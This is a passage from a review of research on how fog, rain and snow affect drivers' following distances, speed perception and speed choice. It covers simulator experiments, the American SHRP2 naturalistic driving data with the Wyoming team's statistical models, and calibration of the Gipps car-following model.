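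In *The Influence of Fog on Motion Discrimination Thresholds in Car Following*, Caro, Cavallo and colleagues had 12 people sit in a simulator behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. They pressed a button as soon as they could tell whether the car was getting closer or further away. Compared with clear weather, they took 0.10 seconds longer when the car's contrast was 5 percent, and 0.27 seconds longer when they could see only its lights. At a contrast of 22 percent, fog made no significant difference.

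In a pilot study with six people, Caro and colleagues kept the visibility distance at 32 metres and varied the distance to the lead car. Fog did not slow responses at distances up to 22.6 metres, but it slowed them by an average of 0.39 seconds at distances between 32 and 64 metres.

Moving closer to the car ahead also leaves a driver less time to respond. At 50 km/h, closing up from 32 to 22.6 metres shortens the time gap by 0.68 seconds. In fog, people also responded faster at the shorter distance, and the time they saved did not differ significantly from the time they lost. Caro and colleagues conclude that a driver can close up within this range without necessarily raising the risk of a collision. But the measured saving was smaller than the loss, and a test of six people is too small to show that the two are equal. At the other distances tested, closing up lost more time than it saved.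 This explanation therefore fits a driver who moves up until the car ahead has a clear outline, but not one who goes closer still.

### Misjudging the distance

The explanations so far assume that drivers know how close they are. Cavallo, Colomb and Doré (2001), in *Distance perception of vehicles rear lights in fog*, tested that assumption in a fog-filled chamber with visibility of 5 to 15 metres. In simulated night-time conditions, people estimated the distance to sets of rear lights 8 to 28 metres away. On average, the lights seemed 60 percent further away than in normal visibility. At that rate, a driver who wanted to stay 40 metres back would follow at 25 metres. The error was greater when the vehicle had one fog light instead of two, or when the lights were close together.

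However, according to later work by Caro that Saffarian and colleagues cite, people overestimate the distance only when fog hides the outline of the car ahead but leaves its lights visible. The Dutch drivers followed closely when they could see the car's outline but not its lights, so this illusion cannot explain their behaviour. It is more relevant to very dense fog at night.

Kang, Ni and Andersen (2008), in *Effects of Reduced Visibility from Fog on Car-Following Performance*, asked drivers in a simulator to keep a set distance from a car whose speed kept changing. Following distance fell only in the thickest of five fog densities. Because the drivers had a set distance to keep, the drop suggests that they misjudged the distance or had trouble controlling it, more than that they wanted to be closer. But they may also have ignored the instruction so that they could keep the car in view.

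### Does fog make speed look slower or faster?

Drivers who underestimate their speed will also overestimate how much time they have to react. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, proposed that this kind of illusion causes many accidents in fog. The Independent's *Fog fools drivers into going faster* (1998) reported that people watching a simulated road thought misty and foggy scenes moved more slowly than clear ones. Others, who tried to drive at set speeds along a winding road, went faster as the view became foggier.

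*Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) argued that earlier experiments had simulated fog wrongly. Researchers had reduced contrast equally across the whole picture, which is more like looking through a dirty windscreen. Real fog hides distant objects much more than near ones, because there are more droplets between them and the driver. In the study's moderate fog, a patch of road 5 metres away kept about 61 percent of its original contrast, and one 30 metres away kept 5 percent. In the uniform version, which was set to have the same overall contrast as the fog, every part of the road kept 72 percent.

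The researchers first showed 12 drivers pairs of moving scenes, asked which was faster, and adjusted the speeds until the two seemed equal. Then 10 other drivers tried to hold speeds of 40, 60 and 90 km/h without a speedometer. The table averages the results over the three speeds.

| View of the road | Speed at which the scene looked as fast as the clear one | Speed at which people drove |
|---|---|---|
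| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Fog, 30 m visibility | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Uniform, moderate loss of contrast | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
| Uniform, severe loss of contrast | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

In realistic fog, people overestimated speed and so drove more slowly. When the loss of contrast was uniform, they underestimated speed and drove faster, as Snowden and colleagues had found.

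Pretto and colleagues attribute the difference to where contrast remains in the visual field. A driver looking ahead sees the distant road in the centre and the nearby road towards the edges. The nearby road appears to move much faster, so if fog hides mainly the centre, most of the remaining visible motion is fast. To test this, they created an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects more than distant ones. Ten drivers trying to hold 60 km/h averaged 67.9 km/h in clear conditions, 53.1 in fog and 104.4 in anti-fog.

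This is good evidence that the distribution of contrast matters, but not that drivers respond to the difference in contrast between the centre and edges of vision. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, points out that near objects also tend to lie lower in the visual field, so drivers could be responding to differences between near and far or between low and high. Sudkamp and Souto (2023), in *The effect of contrast on pedestrians' perception of vehicle speed*, found the same reversal when people judged the speed of approaching vehicles from the roadside, so it is not limited to drivers.

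Carberry, Wood and Owens (2010), in *Effects of reduced contrast on the perception and control of speed*, covered a real car's windows with diffusing filters and had people drive it on a closed course. The filters should resemble a uniform loss of contrast, yet Saffarian and colleagues cite the results as contradicting those of Snowden's group. The type of display may therefore not explain all the disagreement. Drivers in a real car can also judge their speed from sound and vibration.

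If Pretto and colleagues are right about fog, the speed illusion cannot explain close following, because drivers who overestimate their speed should slow down and lengthen the gap. The illusion also doesn't ensure a safe speed. People in the thickest fog averaged 71 km/h when the average target was only 63, because they had already driven too fast in clear conditions. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, they would have needed about 52 metres to stop on a dry road, but they could see only 10. They faced no obstacles and had been asked to hold a particular speed, so their speed in the experiment is weak evidence of how fast they would drive in real fog.

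### Lighter fog, denser fog and sudden stops

Most of these experiments used fog so thick that drivers could easily lose sight of the car ahead. Measurements on the British M4 motorway show short gaps also become more common in lighter fog. White and Jeffery, in *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980), recorded speeds and gaps in daytime fog with visibility down to 150 metres. According to Saffarian and colleagues' summary, gaps shortened in both metres and seconds once visibility fell below 200 metres. At 150 metres, about 30 percent of vehicles were within two seconds of the one ahead, about 2.5 times the share in clear weather.

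Drivers could have kept the car ahead in view from farther back. At 100 km/h, a two-second gap is 56 metres, and with 150 metres of visibility a dark car at that distance still has a contrast of about 33 percent. Caro and colleagues did not find slower responses even at much lower contrasts. Bunching is a more likely explanation, since White and Jeffery also observed less overtaking in fog. When drivers overtake less, faster ones collect behind slower ones, which produces more short gaps even if nobody wants to follow closely.

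Recent simulator work mostly supports a link between denser fog and shorter following distances. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that average following distance increased as fog thinned and as the speed limit rose. Their car-following model for fog, which allows for differences between drivers, reproduced those differences and the average distance better than the popular models they compared it with.

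*Study on the Mechanism of Urban Road Car-Following Safety*, the 2026 experiment described earlier, found no significant difference in following distance between fog and sunshine, but drivers matched the lead car's speed more closely in fog. The standard deviation of the difference in speed between the two cars fell from 7.0 km/h in sunshine to 4.5 km/h in fog. The Dutch drivers did much the same when their lead car kept changing speed. Staying close in fog therefore takes constant pedal adjustments, whereas a driver further back can ignore small changes in the lead car's speed.

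The 2026 experiment also seems to show that fog makes steering harder. On straight road, the average steering-wheel angle was 0.073 radians in fog, 0.042 in snow and 0.039 in sunshine. Yet the paper reports a significant difference between sunshine and snow, but none between sunshine and fog. That is hard to reconcile with the averages, so the steering result needs confirmation. The number of collisions did not differ significantly between weather conditions (p = 0.137), but novices had more collisions than experienced drivers. With only 16 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of fog on collisions.

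Traffic in real fog may be less smooth. Pandit and Budhkar (2025) recorded the paths of vehicles on an Indian highway in visibility of 50 to 1,000 metres and found abrupt braking and acceleration in dense fog. A driver who follows closely has little time to respond to these changes in speed.

Tan and colleagues simulated a car stopping suddenly in a line of traffic in fog. With the line moving at 40 km/h, three of the cars behind crashed if drivers ignored the next lane, and two crashed if drivers copied that lane's speed strongly enough. When drivers copied it less strongly, three cars crashed at 40 km/h, two at 30, one at 20 and none at 10. The cars started only 3 metres apart, far closer than in any of the experiments above, so the exact numbers mean little for real roads. Lower speeds help on real roads too, though, because a slower car needs less distance to stop.

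Saffarian and colleagues advise against telling drivers in fog to leave longer gaps, and would encourage them to slow down instead. At 80 km/h on a dry road, a car needs about 61 metres to stop with a 1.5-second reaction time, but drivers in a Dutch simulator could see only about 35 metres ahead. A driver who dropped back until the lead car was out of sight but stayed at 80 km/h would lose it as a guide and still be unable to stop for a stationary obstacle. One man in the simulator slowed to 40 km/h, which cut his stopping distance to about 24 metres, but on a real motorway he would have risked being hit from behind.

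Staying at 26 metres does not solve the problem either. At 80 km/h, that is a gap of 1.2 seconds, too short for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, even if both cars brake equally hard. Saffarian and colleagues suggest that close following may reduce the actual danger as well as the feeling of it, but they did not test this, because their lead car never made an emergency stop. Whether drivers avoid the danger depends mainly on how much they slow down when no experimenter has set their speed.

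## Speed choice in thousands of recorded American trips

Drivers chose their own speeds in the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), the largest American study of its kind. About 3,400 volunteers in Florida, Indiana, New York, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Washington made more than five million trips in their own cars, which carried cameras, radar and other sensors. A companion database holds the speed limits, curves and other features of the roads they used most.

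The recordings had no weather labels, so researchers studying snow first had to identify the trips that included it. Ahmed, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues (2018) at the University of Wyoming did this in *Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions*, a study for the state's transportation department, which wanted to improve the variable speed limits on its interstates. They found that drivers slowed a lot in snow and much less in rain or fog.

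### Finding the bad weather

The researchers searched for motorway trips in three ways. The first, looking for cars with their wipers on, worked poorly because about 85 percent of the trips had no wiper data, and the sensor recorded the position of the switch, not how fast the blades moved. In Honda Civics, the camera sat above the reach of the wipers, so rain blurred the video.

The second way was to use records from more than 250 airport weather stations and request every trip within five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) of a station that had reported rain, snow or fog. The third was to use each weather-related crash in the road database as evidence of bad weather and look for other people's trips nearby.

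These searches flagged 11,164 trips, but the researchers could confirm only 4,094, or 37 percent, by watching the videos. Garcia, McDowell and colleagues (2017) explain in *Implementation of SHRP2 Results within the Wyoming Connected Vehicle Variable Speed Limit*, an early report on the same project, that the team had applied each weather event to the whole day, so one shower could flag a trip made hours later in sunshine. Searching this way also helped the team find trips on roads that were still wet or snowy after the sky had cleared.

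Ahmed, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues, in *Use of the SHRP2 Safety Data for Investigation of Driver Behavior*, list the confirmed trips by search method:

| Conditions | Wipers | Weather stations | Crash records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 507 | 2,374 | 132 | 3,013 |
| Snow | 29 | 175 | 116 | 320 |
| Fog | 14 | 157 | 63 | 234 |
| Wet road, clear weather | 10 | 298 | 9 | 317 |
| Snowy road, clear weather | 0 | 182 | 28 | 210 |
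| All | 560 | 3,186 | 348 | 4,094 |

Crash records supplied 36 percent of the snow trips and 27 percent of the fog trips, but only 4 percent of the rain trips. Snow and fog that cause crashes are probably worse than average, so the sample may exaggerate how much drivers slow down in ordinary snow or fog.

For each flagged trip, the team also requested two trips in clear weather by the same driver on the same route. Otherwise, a comparison of snowy and clear trips could reflect differences between New Yorkers and Floridians, or between cautious and hasty drivers. Some differences remain, since the same person may drive the same road at another hour, in different traffic or in more of a hurry.

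Weather often changed during a trip, so the researchers divided each trip into one-minute segments, about 1.7 kilometres at 100 km/h. Trained viewers watched the video and recorded the weather, road surface, visibility and traffic in each segment. They rated traffic on a six-step scale from A (free-flowing) to F (jammed).

### Odds ratios and shares

The team's main speed analysis used a random sample of 212 trips in bad weather (102 in rain, 88 in snow and 22 in fog) and 424 matched trips in clear weather, by 145 drivers. They first counted the one-minute segments driven below the speed limit and those driven above it.

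In snow, drivers were below the speed limit in 773 segments and above it in 441, so the odds of driving below the limit were 1.753. On the matched trips in clear weather, drivers were below the limit in 386 segments and above it in 1,525, which gives odds of 0.253. The odds of driving below the limit were therefore 6.9 times as high in snow.

Ahmed and colleagues describe this as driving below the limit being 7 times more likely in snow, but that is not what an odds ratio means. Drivers were below the limit in 64 percent of the snow segments and 20 percent of the clear ones, so it was about 3.2 times as likely. The same calculation for rain and fog gives smaller gaps between the two measures:

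| Weather | Share of segments below the limit | Share on matched clear trips | Ratio of the shares | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 64% | 20% | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| Rain | 47% | 25% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Fog | 32% | 18% | 1.8 | 2.1 |

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the shares only when the outcome is rare. If the shares were 2 percent and 1 percent, for example, their ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio would be 2.02. Driving below the limit is common enough that the two differ widely.

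Comparing speeds with the speed limit is also a crude way to measure how drivers respond to weather. A driver who slows from 125 to 115 km/h because of the weather, where the limit is 110, still counts as above the limit.

### Separating weather from visibility and traffic

Drivers may slow down in snow because of the snow itself, because they can't see far, or because the cars ahead have slowed. To separate these causes, Ahmed and colleagues fitted an ordered logit model, a regression for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. They used 10,606 one-minute segments and four speed categories: more than 10 percent above the limit, up to 10 percent above, up to 14 percent below, and more than 14 percent below.

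With the categories numbered from 1 for the fastest to 4 for the slowest, the model is

ln( P(Y ≥ j) / P(Y < j) ) = α_j + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where Y is the category of a segment and j is 2, 3 or 4. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a driver is in category j or a slower one. Each x stands for a condition, such as snow, and is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. Its coefficient β shifts the odds, and raising e to the power β gives the odds ratio. For snow, β is 2.23, so the odds ratio is about 9.3.

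Combining the odds ratios with the intercepts α_j gives probabilities, which the table shows for the model's reference driver, a single man aged 40 or under who drove less than 10,000 miles in the past year. Each row changes only one of the reference conditions, which are clear weather, good visibility and free-flowing traffic.

| Condition | Odds ratio | Chance of driving below the limit | Chance of driving more than 14% below it |
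|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 21% | 7% |
| Fog | 1.29 | 26% | 9% |
| Rain | 1.55 | 30% | 11% |
| Reduced visibility | 1.75 | 32% | 12% |
| Heavier traffic (C to F) | 3.60 | 50% | 22% |
| Snow | 9.29 | 72% | 42% |

Heavier traffic had a larger effect than rain, fog or reduced visibility. A study that ignored it could easily mistake a queue for caution.

The odds ratio for fog, 1.29, is misleadingly small because the model counts reduced visibility separately, and fog normally reduces visibility. For a driver in fog who also has trouble seeing, the combined odds ratio is 1.29 multiplied by the 1.75 for reduced visibility, or about 2.3. The same calculation for rain gives 2.7. These results are close to the odds ratios from the simple counts, which are 2.1 for fog and 2.7 for rain.

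*Impact of Rain Intensity on Interstate Traffic Speeds Using Connected Vehicle Data* (2023), a paper from Purdue University, cites the odds ratio of 1.55 for rain as a 55 percent increase in the probability of slowing down. For the reference driver, the chance of driving below the limit rises in rain from 21 to 30 percent, a relative increase of 39 percent. In heavier traffic it rises from 50 to 60 percent, a relative increase of 22 percent. The increase depends on how likely the driver was to be below the limit without rain, so no single percentage can replace the odds ratio.

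The team also used a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the data into groups with speeds as similar as possible. The tree misclassified 42 percent of segments, compared with 75 percent for random guessing among four equal categories. On snowy roads with heavier traffic, drivers had an 86 percent chance of being more than 14 percent below the limit. In free-flowing traffic with reduced visibility, the chance was 56 percent, about the same as the 59 percent for people who could see well but had driven less than 20,000 miles in the past year. Among those drivers, at least, snow seems to have mattered more than visibility.

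In *Parametric Ordinal Logistic Regression and Non-Parametric Decision Tree Approaches*, the journal version of this analysis, Ghasemzadeh, Hammit and Ahmed name weather, traffic and the speed limit as the most important influences on speed.

### How much drivers slowed down

Odds ratios show how often drivers fell below a threshold, but not how much speed they gave up. The team's slides give average speeds for the same 212 trips and their matches:

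| Weather | Average speed | Matched clear trips | Difference | Compared with the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 87.7 km/h | 106.1 km/h | −17% | 10% below |
| Rain | 91.7 km/h | 97.9 km/h | −6% | 1% above |
| Fog | 104.4 km/h | 108.1 km/h | −3% | 3% above |

Garcia and colleagues report speeds 17.3 percent below the posted limit in snow, 6.3 percent below in rain and 3.9 percent below in fog. But the averages show that the snow and rain figures are reductions from speeds on the matched clear-weather trips. The difference matters for setting speed limits, because drivers in rain still averaged slightly above the posted limit.

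Speeds also varied much more in snow, with a standard deviation of 21.8 km/h compared with 13.0 km/h in clear weather. One driver averaged 64 km/h in a whiteout near Buffalo, New York, and 100 km/h on the same route in clear weather. Yet drivers exceeded the speed limit in more than a third of the snow segments. Large speed differences are themselves a hazard because faster drivers catch up with slower ones, and everyone needs longer to stop in snow.

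The speed reductions in free-flowing traffic differed greatly between states. In snow, drivers slowed by about 18 percent in New York and 9 percent in Pennsylvania. In rain, the reductions ranged from 3 percent in Washington to 33 percent in Indiana, and in fog from 2 percent in Washington to 6 percent in Florida.

Ahmed and colleagues take this as a reason to calibrate driving models to local drivers and their familiarity with the weather. They may be right, but the Indiana figure is based on only 1 percent of the rain segments. If that means 1 percent of the 471 counted earlier, it is about five minutes of driving. The rain may also have differed between states, since a steady drizzle and a cloudburst both count as rain here. New York supplied 74 percent of the snow segments, so the snow results mostly reflect driving there.

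### Near and distant fog

The main speed analysis had only 22 trips in fog, so the team separately studied 124 fog trips and 248 matched trips in clear weather. Sixty-two people drove these trips, and more than 80 percent of the drivers were under 34.

Viewers could not measure visibility in metres from the videos, so they sorted the fog by what they could see. In "near fog" they could see only a few road markings and could not read the signs. In "distant fog" they could see the markings, signs and surrounding traffic, but not the horizon.

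In free-flowing traffic, drivers averaged 98.9 km/h in near fog, 10 percent slower than the 109.9 km/h they averaged on the matched clear trips. In distant fog they averaged 105.7 km/h, about 3 percent slower than the 108.7 km/h on matched clear trips. Average speed in near fog was still 1.6 percent above the limit, compared with 8.4 percent above it in clear weather.

These drivers slowed down, contrary to the idea that fog makes people speed up because the road seems to move more slowly. The recordings do not show whether they overestimated their speed, as Pretto and colleagues' participants did, or decided to be careful. They could also check their speed on a working speedometer.

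Drivers were below the limit in 34 percent of the near-fog segments and 17 percent of the matched clear-weather segments, an odds ratio of 2.4. The published table lists the clear-weather counts as 386 and 1,525, the same as in the snow comparison, which would make the clear-weather share 20 percent. The odds ratio is consistent with the published percentages, so the counts are probably a copying error.

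A second ordered logit model gives odds ratios of 1.31 for near fog and 1.29 for distant fog. Average speed fell more than three times as much in near fog, but the ratios are nearly equal, probably because the model includes reduced visibility as a separate variable, with an odds ratio of 1.64. The odds ratio for a wet road was higher, at 2.15, so drivers seem to have responded to the road surface as well as to what they could see. However, a wet road in fog may also mean drizzle or thicker fog.

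The ordered logit model assumes that each condition has the same odds ratio at every speed threshold. Near fog, for example, must raise the odds of driving below the limit by the same factor as the odds of driving more than 28 percent below it, the slowest category in this study. The team's own test rejected this assumption (χ² = 1,313 with 48 degrees of freedom). Such tests reject easily in large samples, but the odds ratios are still best read as averages across the thresholds.

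The results on experience are relevant to Fuller's theory, which predicts that less capable drivers slow down more when the task gets harder. In good visibility, drivers with more than ten years' experience had 1.80 times the odds of being in a slower speed category compared with less experienced drivers. In reduced visibility the odds ratio was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 1.30), so the two groups drove at about the same speed relative to the limit. The less experienced drivers slowed down in reduced visibility, while the experienced drivers hardly changed their speed.

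Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the experienced drivers' confidence, and it also fits Fuller's theory. But the experienced drivers were already slower in good visibility, so they had less reason to change their speed. There were also probably few of them, because the sample was so young.

### Light and heavy rain

In a larger sample of rain trips, the team compared speeds in free-flowing traffic with those on matched clear trips. Drivers averaged 98.2 km/h in light rain, about 5 percent slower than the 102.9 km/h on the matched clear trips. In heavy rain they averaged 93.7 km/h, about 8 percent slower than the 101.6 km/h on the clear trips matched to that group.

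A pilot study had found twice that effect. Average speed on seven heavy-rain trips in Florida and Washington was 85.1 km/h, 16 percent lower than the 101.4 km/h on the matched trips. The study counted a trip as heavy rain only if the wipers were at their fastest setting for more than 75 percent of it, so it probably selected worse storms. With so few trips, one or two cautious drivers could also have lowered the average.

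The Purdue researchers had far more data, from ordinary cars that report their position every few seconds. They compared speeds on 275,422 short stretches of driving on Indiana interstates with the average speed at the same place in dry periods within four hours. In very heavy rain, more than 8 millimetres an hour, average speed was about 8.4 percent lower. Their weather data had only hourly values for squares three kilometres wide, so some cars recorded in "very heavy rain" may have been in lighter rain. Even so, the result is close to the Wyoming team's 8 percent.

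Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh (2018), in *The impacts of heavy rain on speed and headway Behaviors*, also used SHRP2 trips matched by driver, vehicle and route. They fitted a partial proportional odds model, an ordered logit that allows an odds ratio to differ between thresholds. Their best-known result is that the probability of driving more than 5 km/h below the speed limit increased by 23% in light rain and 29% in heavy rain. These percentages are easy to mistake for cuts in speed.

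The wording does not make clear whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. Suppose a driver is that far below the limit 20 percent of the time in clear weather. A relative increase of 23 percent would raise this to about 25 percent, while an increase of 23 percentage points would raise it to 43 percent. Under either reading, the figure describes how often drivers go that slowly, not how much they slow down. A 23 percent cut in speed would mean slowing from 100 to 77 km/h, far more than the Wyoming team measured in light rain.

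### Keeping to the lane in heavy rain

Slowing down gives drivers more time to steer, but heavy rain may still make it harder to stay in the lane. Researchers usually measure lane keeping by the standard deviation of lane position, which is larger the more a car weaves from side to side.

The pilot study classed a trip as poor lane-keeping if this standard deviation exceeded 50 centimetres. Across 147 trips, heavy rain raised the odds of poor lane-keeping by a factor of 3.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 11.3). Light rain made no significant difference.

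The team then studied 196 rain trips and 392 matched clear ones, minute by minute, and lowered the cut-off to 20 centimetres. The odds ratio for poor lane keeping in heavy rain, compared with clear weather, was 2.2. The model also has terms for heavy rain combined with traffic, speed limit, number of lanes and other factors, so the full effect on a real road depends on those too. With three lanes, the term for lanes alone would nearly double the odds ratio. For light rain, the odds ratio was 0.43, which would mean that drivers kept their lane better than in clear weather.

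In a different kind of model, which fits separate straight lines to different ranges of the data, weather was three times as important to lane-keeping as the next factor, the speed limit. But simple averages suggest that drivers, if anything, kept closer to the centre of the lane in heavy rain. On matched trips in free-flowing traffic, they averaged 15 centimetres from the centre when to its right and 17 when to its left, compared with 18 on both sides in clear weather. Their position varied more to the left in heavy rain, but less to the right.

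One problem is that a computer estimated lane position from the video. The camera filmed through the same rain the driver faced, so errors in finding the lane markings could look like weaving. Ahmed and colleagues call the measurements noisy but still reliable in heavy rain.

Lane changes also complicate the lane-keeping results. Drivers changed lanes less often in heavy rain, and the researchers tried to separate lane changes from unintended drifting. Yet in both models, lane-keeping was worse in free-flowing traffic, which the researchers explain partly by drivers having more room to change lanes. This suggests that some lane changes were still counted as poor lane-keeping. The evidence that heavy rain makes drivers weave is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them slow down.

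### Many minutes from few drivers

The speed model used 10,606 one-minute segments from 636 trips, or about 17 per trip. Segments from the same trip are not independent, because a driver who is cautious at 8:05 is probably still cautious at 8:06, on much the same road and in much the same weather. An ordinary ordered logit model treats them as independent, so its confidence intervals are too narrow.

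A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If speeds in any two minutes of the same trip have a correlation of 0.5, an assumed value, the margins of error should be about three times as wide:

| Weather | Odds ratio | Published 95% interval | Interval with margins three times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 9.29 | 8.33–10.36 | about 6.5–13 |
| Rain | 1.55 | 1.31–1.83 | about 0.9–2.6 |
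| Fog | 1.29 | 1.08–1.55 | about 0.8–2.2 |

The effect of snow would remain beyond doubt, but the separate effects of rain and fog might be due to chance. The drop in average speed in heavy rain is better supported, because the Purdue researchers found nearly the same drop in independent data.

Results about types of driver are even less reliable, because each person contributes many minutes of data but has only one sex, age and marital status. In the main speed model, women had slightly higher odds than men of being in a slower category (odds ratio 1.09), but in the fog model they had lower odds (0.78). Both results are statistically significant.

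The drivers were also unusually young. In SHRP2, 39 percent of participants were under 25, and most of those in the Wyoming samples were under 30. Drivers over 40 were somewhat more likely to be in a slower category in both models, so a sample with a more typical mix of ages would probably show lower speeds. It might not show a larger response to weather, since older drivers may also be slower in clear weather.

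According to the Purdue paper, SHRP2 studies include little night driving. The Wyoming team excluded night trips from its wiper search because the video was too poor. In the Indiana data, drivers were 1.68 times as likely to slow down at night, so daytime recordings probably understate the response over a whole day.

Like road sensors, the recordings miss people who stay home in bad weather, and matching cannot correct for that. The 17 percent speed reduction in snow is therefore an average for people willing to drive in it.

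## Following distance in the same American recordings, and the models fitted to it

*Evaluation of weather-related freeway car-following behavior*, by Hammit, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues, used the SHRP2 recordings to compare how the same people followed other vehicles in clear and in bad weather. Drivers left slightly longer time gaps in rain and much longer ones in snow. The researchers then fitted a standard car-following model to the trips, but few of its parameters changed consistently with the weather.

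Engineers who simulate traffic in bad weather have to choose parameter values for the simulated drivers. Ahmed and colleagues, from the same Wyoming team, planned to turn the car-following results into guidance for such simulations. The simulations could help evaluate safety measures.

### Time gaps by weather

The study covered 32 drivers and 270 trips, grouped into 111 sets. Each set contained trips by one driver on one route in different weather. A program searched the trips for car-following events, in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least 20 seconds, stayed within 60 metres of it and kept moving at 1 metre per second or faster. These events made up 48 percent of the average trip.

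| Weather | Sets of trips | Increase in average time gap over clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Very light rain | 24 | 0.11 s |
| Light rain | 59 | 0.13 s |
| Moderate rain | 17 | 0.24 s |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 0.15 s |
| Fog | 2 | 0.07 s |
| Snow | 4 | 1.64 s |

Most of the data are for very light to moderate rain, in which drivers increased their gap to the vehicle ahead by at most a quarter of a second, or about 6 metres at the average speed of 93 km/h. The increase in snow was much larger, but that result comes from only four sets of trips. Time-to-collision showed no clear pattern.

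Part of the increase in time gaps in snow probably comes from driving more slowly. At 88 km/h, the average speed in snow in the Wyoming speed study, the 60-metre limit allows a time gap of at most 2.5 seconds. Longer gaps could enter the data only at lower speeds.

Drivers left a gap 0.07 seconds longer in fog than on their own clear trips. The plain average gap was shorter in fog (1.12 seconds) than in mild weather (1.26 seconds), but that average doesn't compare each driver with themselves.

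In medium to heavy snow, the simple average gap between vehicles was 2.24 seconds. The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American guide to how much traffic a road can carry, implies a gap of 1.58 seconds in such snow and 1.40 seconds in mild weather. Simulations based on the manual may understate how much drivers lengthen their gaps in snow, but four sets of trips are too few to justify correcting the manual.

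### The Gipps model

A car-following model calculates a driver's next move from the driver's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the distance between them. Hammit and colleagues used a model that Gipps published in 1981. It calculates two speeds, and the driver adopts the lower one after a reaction time τ:

v_free = v + 2.5·a·τ·(1 − v/V)·√(0.025 + v/V)

v_safe = −b·τ + √( b²τ² + b·[2(s − s₀) − v·τ + u²/b̂] )

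The symbols are:

- v, the driver's current speed, and u, the speed of the vehicle ahead;
- V, the speed the driver would choose on an empty road;
- a, the greatest acceleration the driver wants to use;
- b, the hardest braking the driver is willing to use;
- b̂, the hardest braking the driver expects from the vehicle ahead;
- s, the following distance, and s₀, the distance the driver leaves at a standstill.

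The free speed brings the driver smoothly up to V. The safe speed is the highest at which the driver could still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked at b̂. A slower reaction lowers the safe speed because the car travels further before the brakes act, and weaker braking by the driver lowers it because the car needs more room to stop. The safe speed rises if the driver expects the vehicle ahead to brake more gently, because that vehicle would then travel further before stopping.

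When both vehicles travel steadily at the same speed, the safe-speed equation simplifies to

s = s₀ + 1.5·v·τ + (v²/2)·(1/b − 1/b̂)

The factor is 1.5 because Gipps added a safety margin of half a reaction time to the reaction time itself. The braking terms cancel when b and b̂ are equal, so a slippery road that weakens both vehicles' braking equally does not lengthen the gap in this model. This matches the earlier calculation for two cars with the same grip.

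### Fitting the model to a trip

To calibrate the model, the researchers simulated a driver behind the recorded lead vehicle and adjusted the six parameters until the simulated following distance matched the real one as closely as possible. They measured the mismatch with the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the two distances. They searched for the best values with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random sets of parameters, keeps those with the smallest errors, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation.

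Fitting a model to distance works better than fitting it to speed, because small errors in speed add up to large errors in position. Yang, Lei and colleagues, in *A Conservative Car Following Model Based on Adverse Weather Conditions*, tried both on vehicles filmed in rain. The error in distance was 0.4 to 0.9 metres when they fitted to distance, and 0.8 to 2.6 metres when they fitted to speed.

The Gipps model fitted the SHRP2 trips about equally well in clear and bad weather, with average errors between 3 and 6 metres. The only significant difference was in moderate rain, where the error was smaller than on the matched clear trips (4.5 against 6.0 metres).

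### Why the gaps changed but the parameters did not

The table gives the average fitted values that affect steady following. Its last column puts them into the steady-following formula at 90 km/h.

| Weather | Reaction time τ | Own braking b | Expected braking b̂ | Standstill distance s₀ | Calculated following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 s | 2.5 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² | 2.9 m | 28 m |
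| Very light rain | 1.1 s | 2.5 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 3.1 m | 33 m |
| Light rain | 1.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | 3.2 m | 24 m |
| Moderate rain | 1.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 3.6 m | 30 m |
| Heavy rain | 1.7 s | 2.2 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² | 3.8 m | 26 m |
| Fog | 1.1 s | 2.9 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 4.4 m | 38 m |
| Snow | 1.2 s | 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m | 49 m |

The parameters can compensate for one another. In heavy rain the fitted reaction time is about twice the clear-weather value, which by itself would add 34 metres to the following distance. But the braking expected of the vehicle ahead is much gentler in the fitted model, and the change in the two braking values removes about 37 metres, so the distance hardly changes.

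Many combinations of reaction time and braking therefore fit a stretch of steady following almost equally well, and the fitting algorithm may return a different one for each trip. Hard braking would help distinguish them, but drivers rarely brake hard. Ahmed and colleagues found no acceleration or braking stronger than 0.3 g (3 m/s²) in free-flowing traffic on either the fog trips or the matched clear ones.

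Averaging the parameters is also a problem because the formula is not linear and the averages may not describe any real driver. The researchers avoided this by simulating every fitted set of parameters behind the same recorded lead vehicle. The heavy-rain sets produced gaps 1.05 seconds longer than the matched clear-weather sets, whereas the averages in the table imply a slightly shorter gap in heavy rain.

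Small samples also make real changes hard to detect. With four pairs of trips, the average change in a parameter must exceed about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the changes to be significant at the 5 percent level. Drivers differ so much that even a large effect of snow could fall below that threshold.

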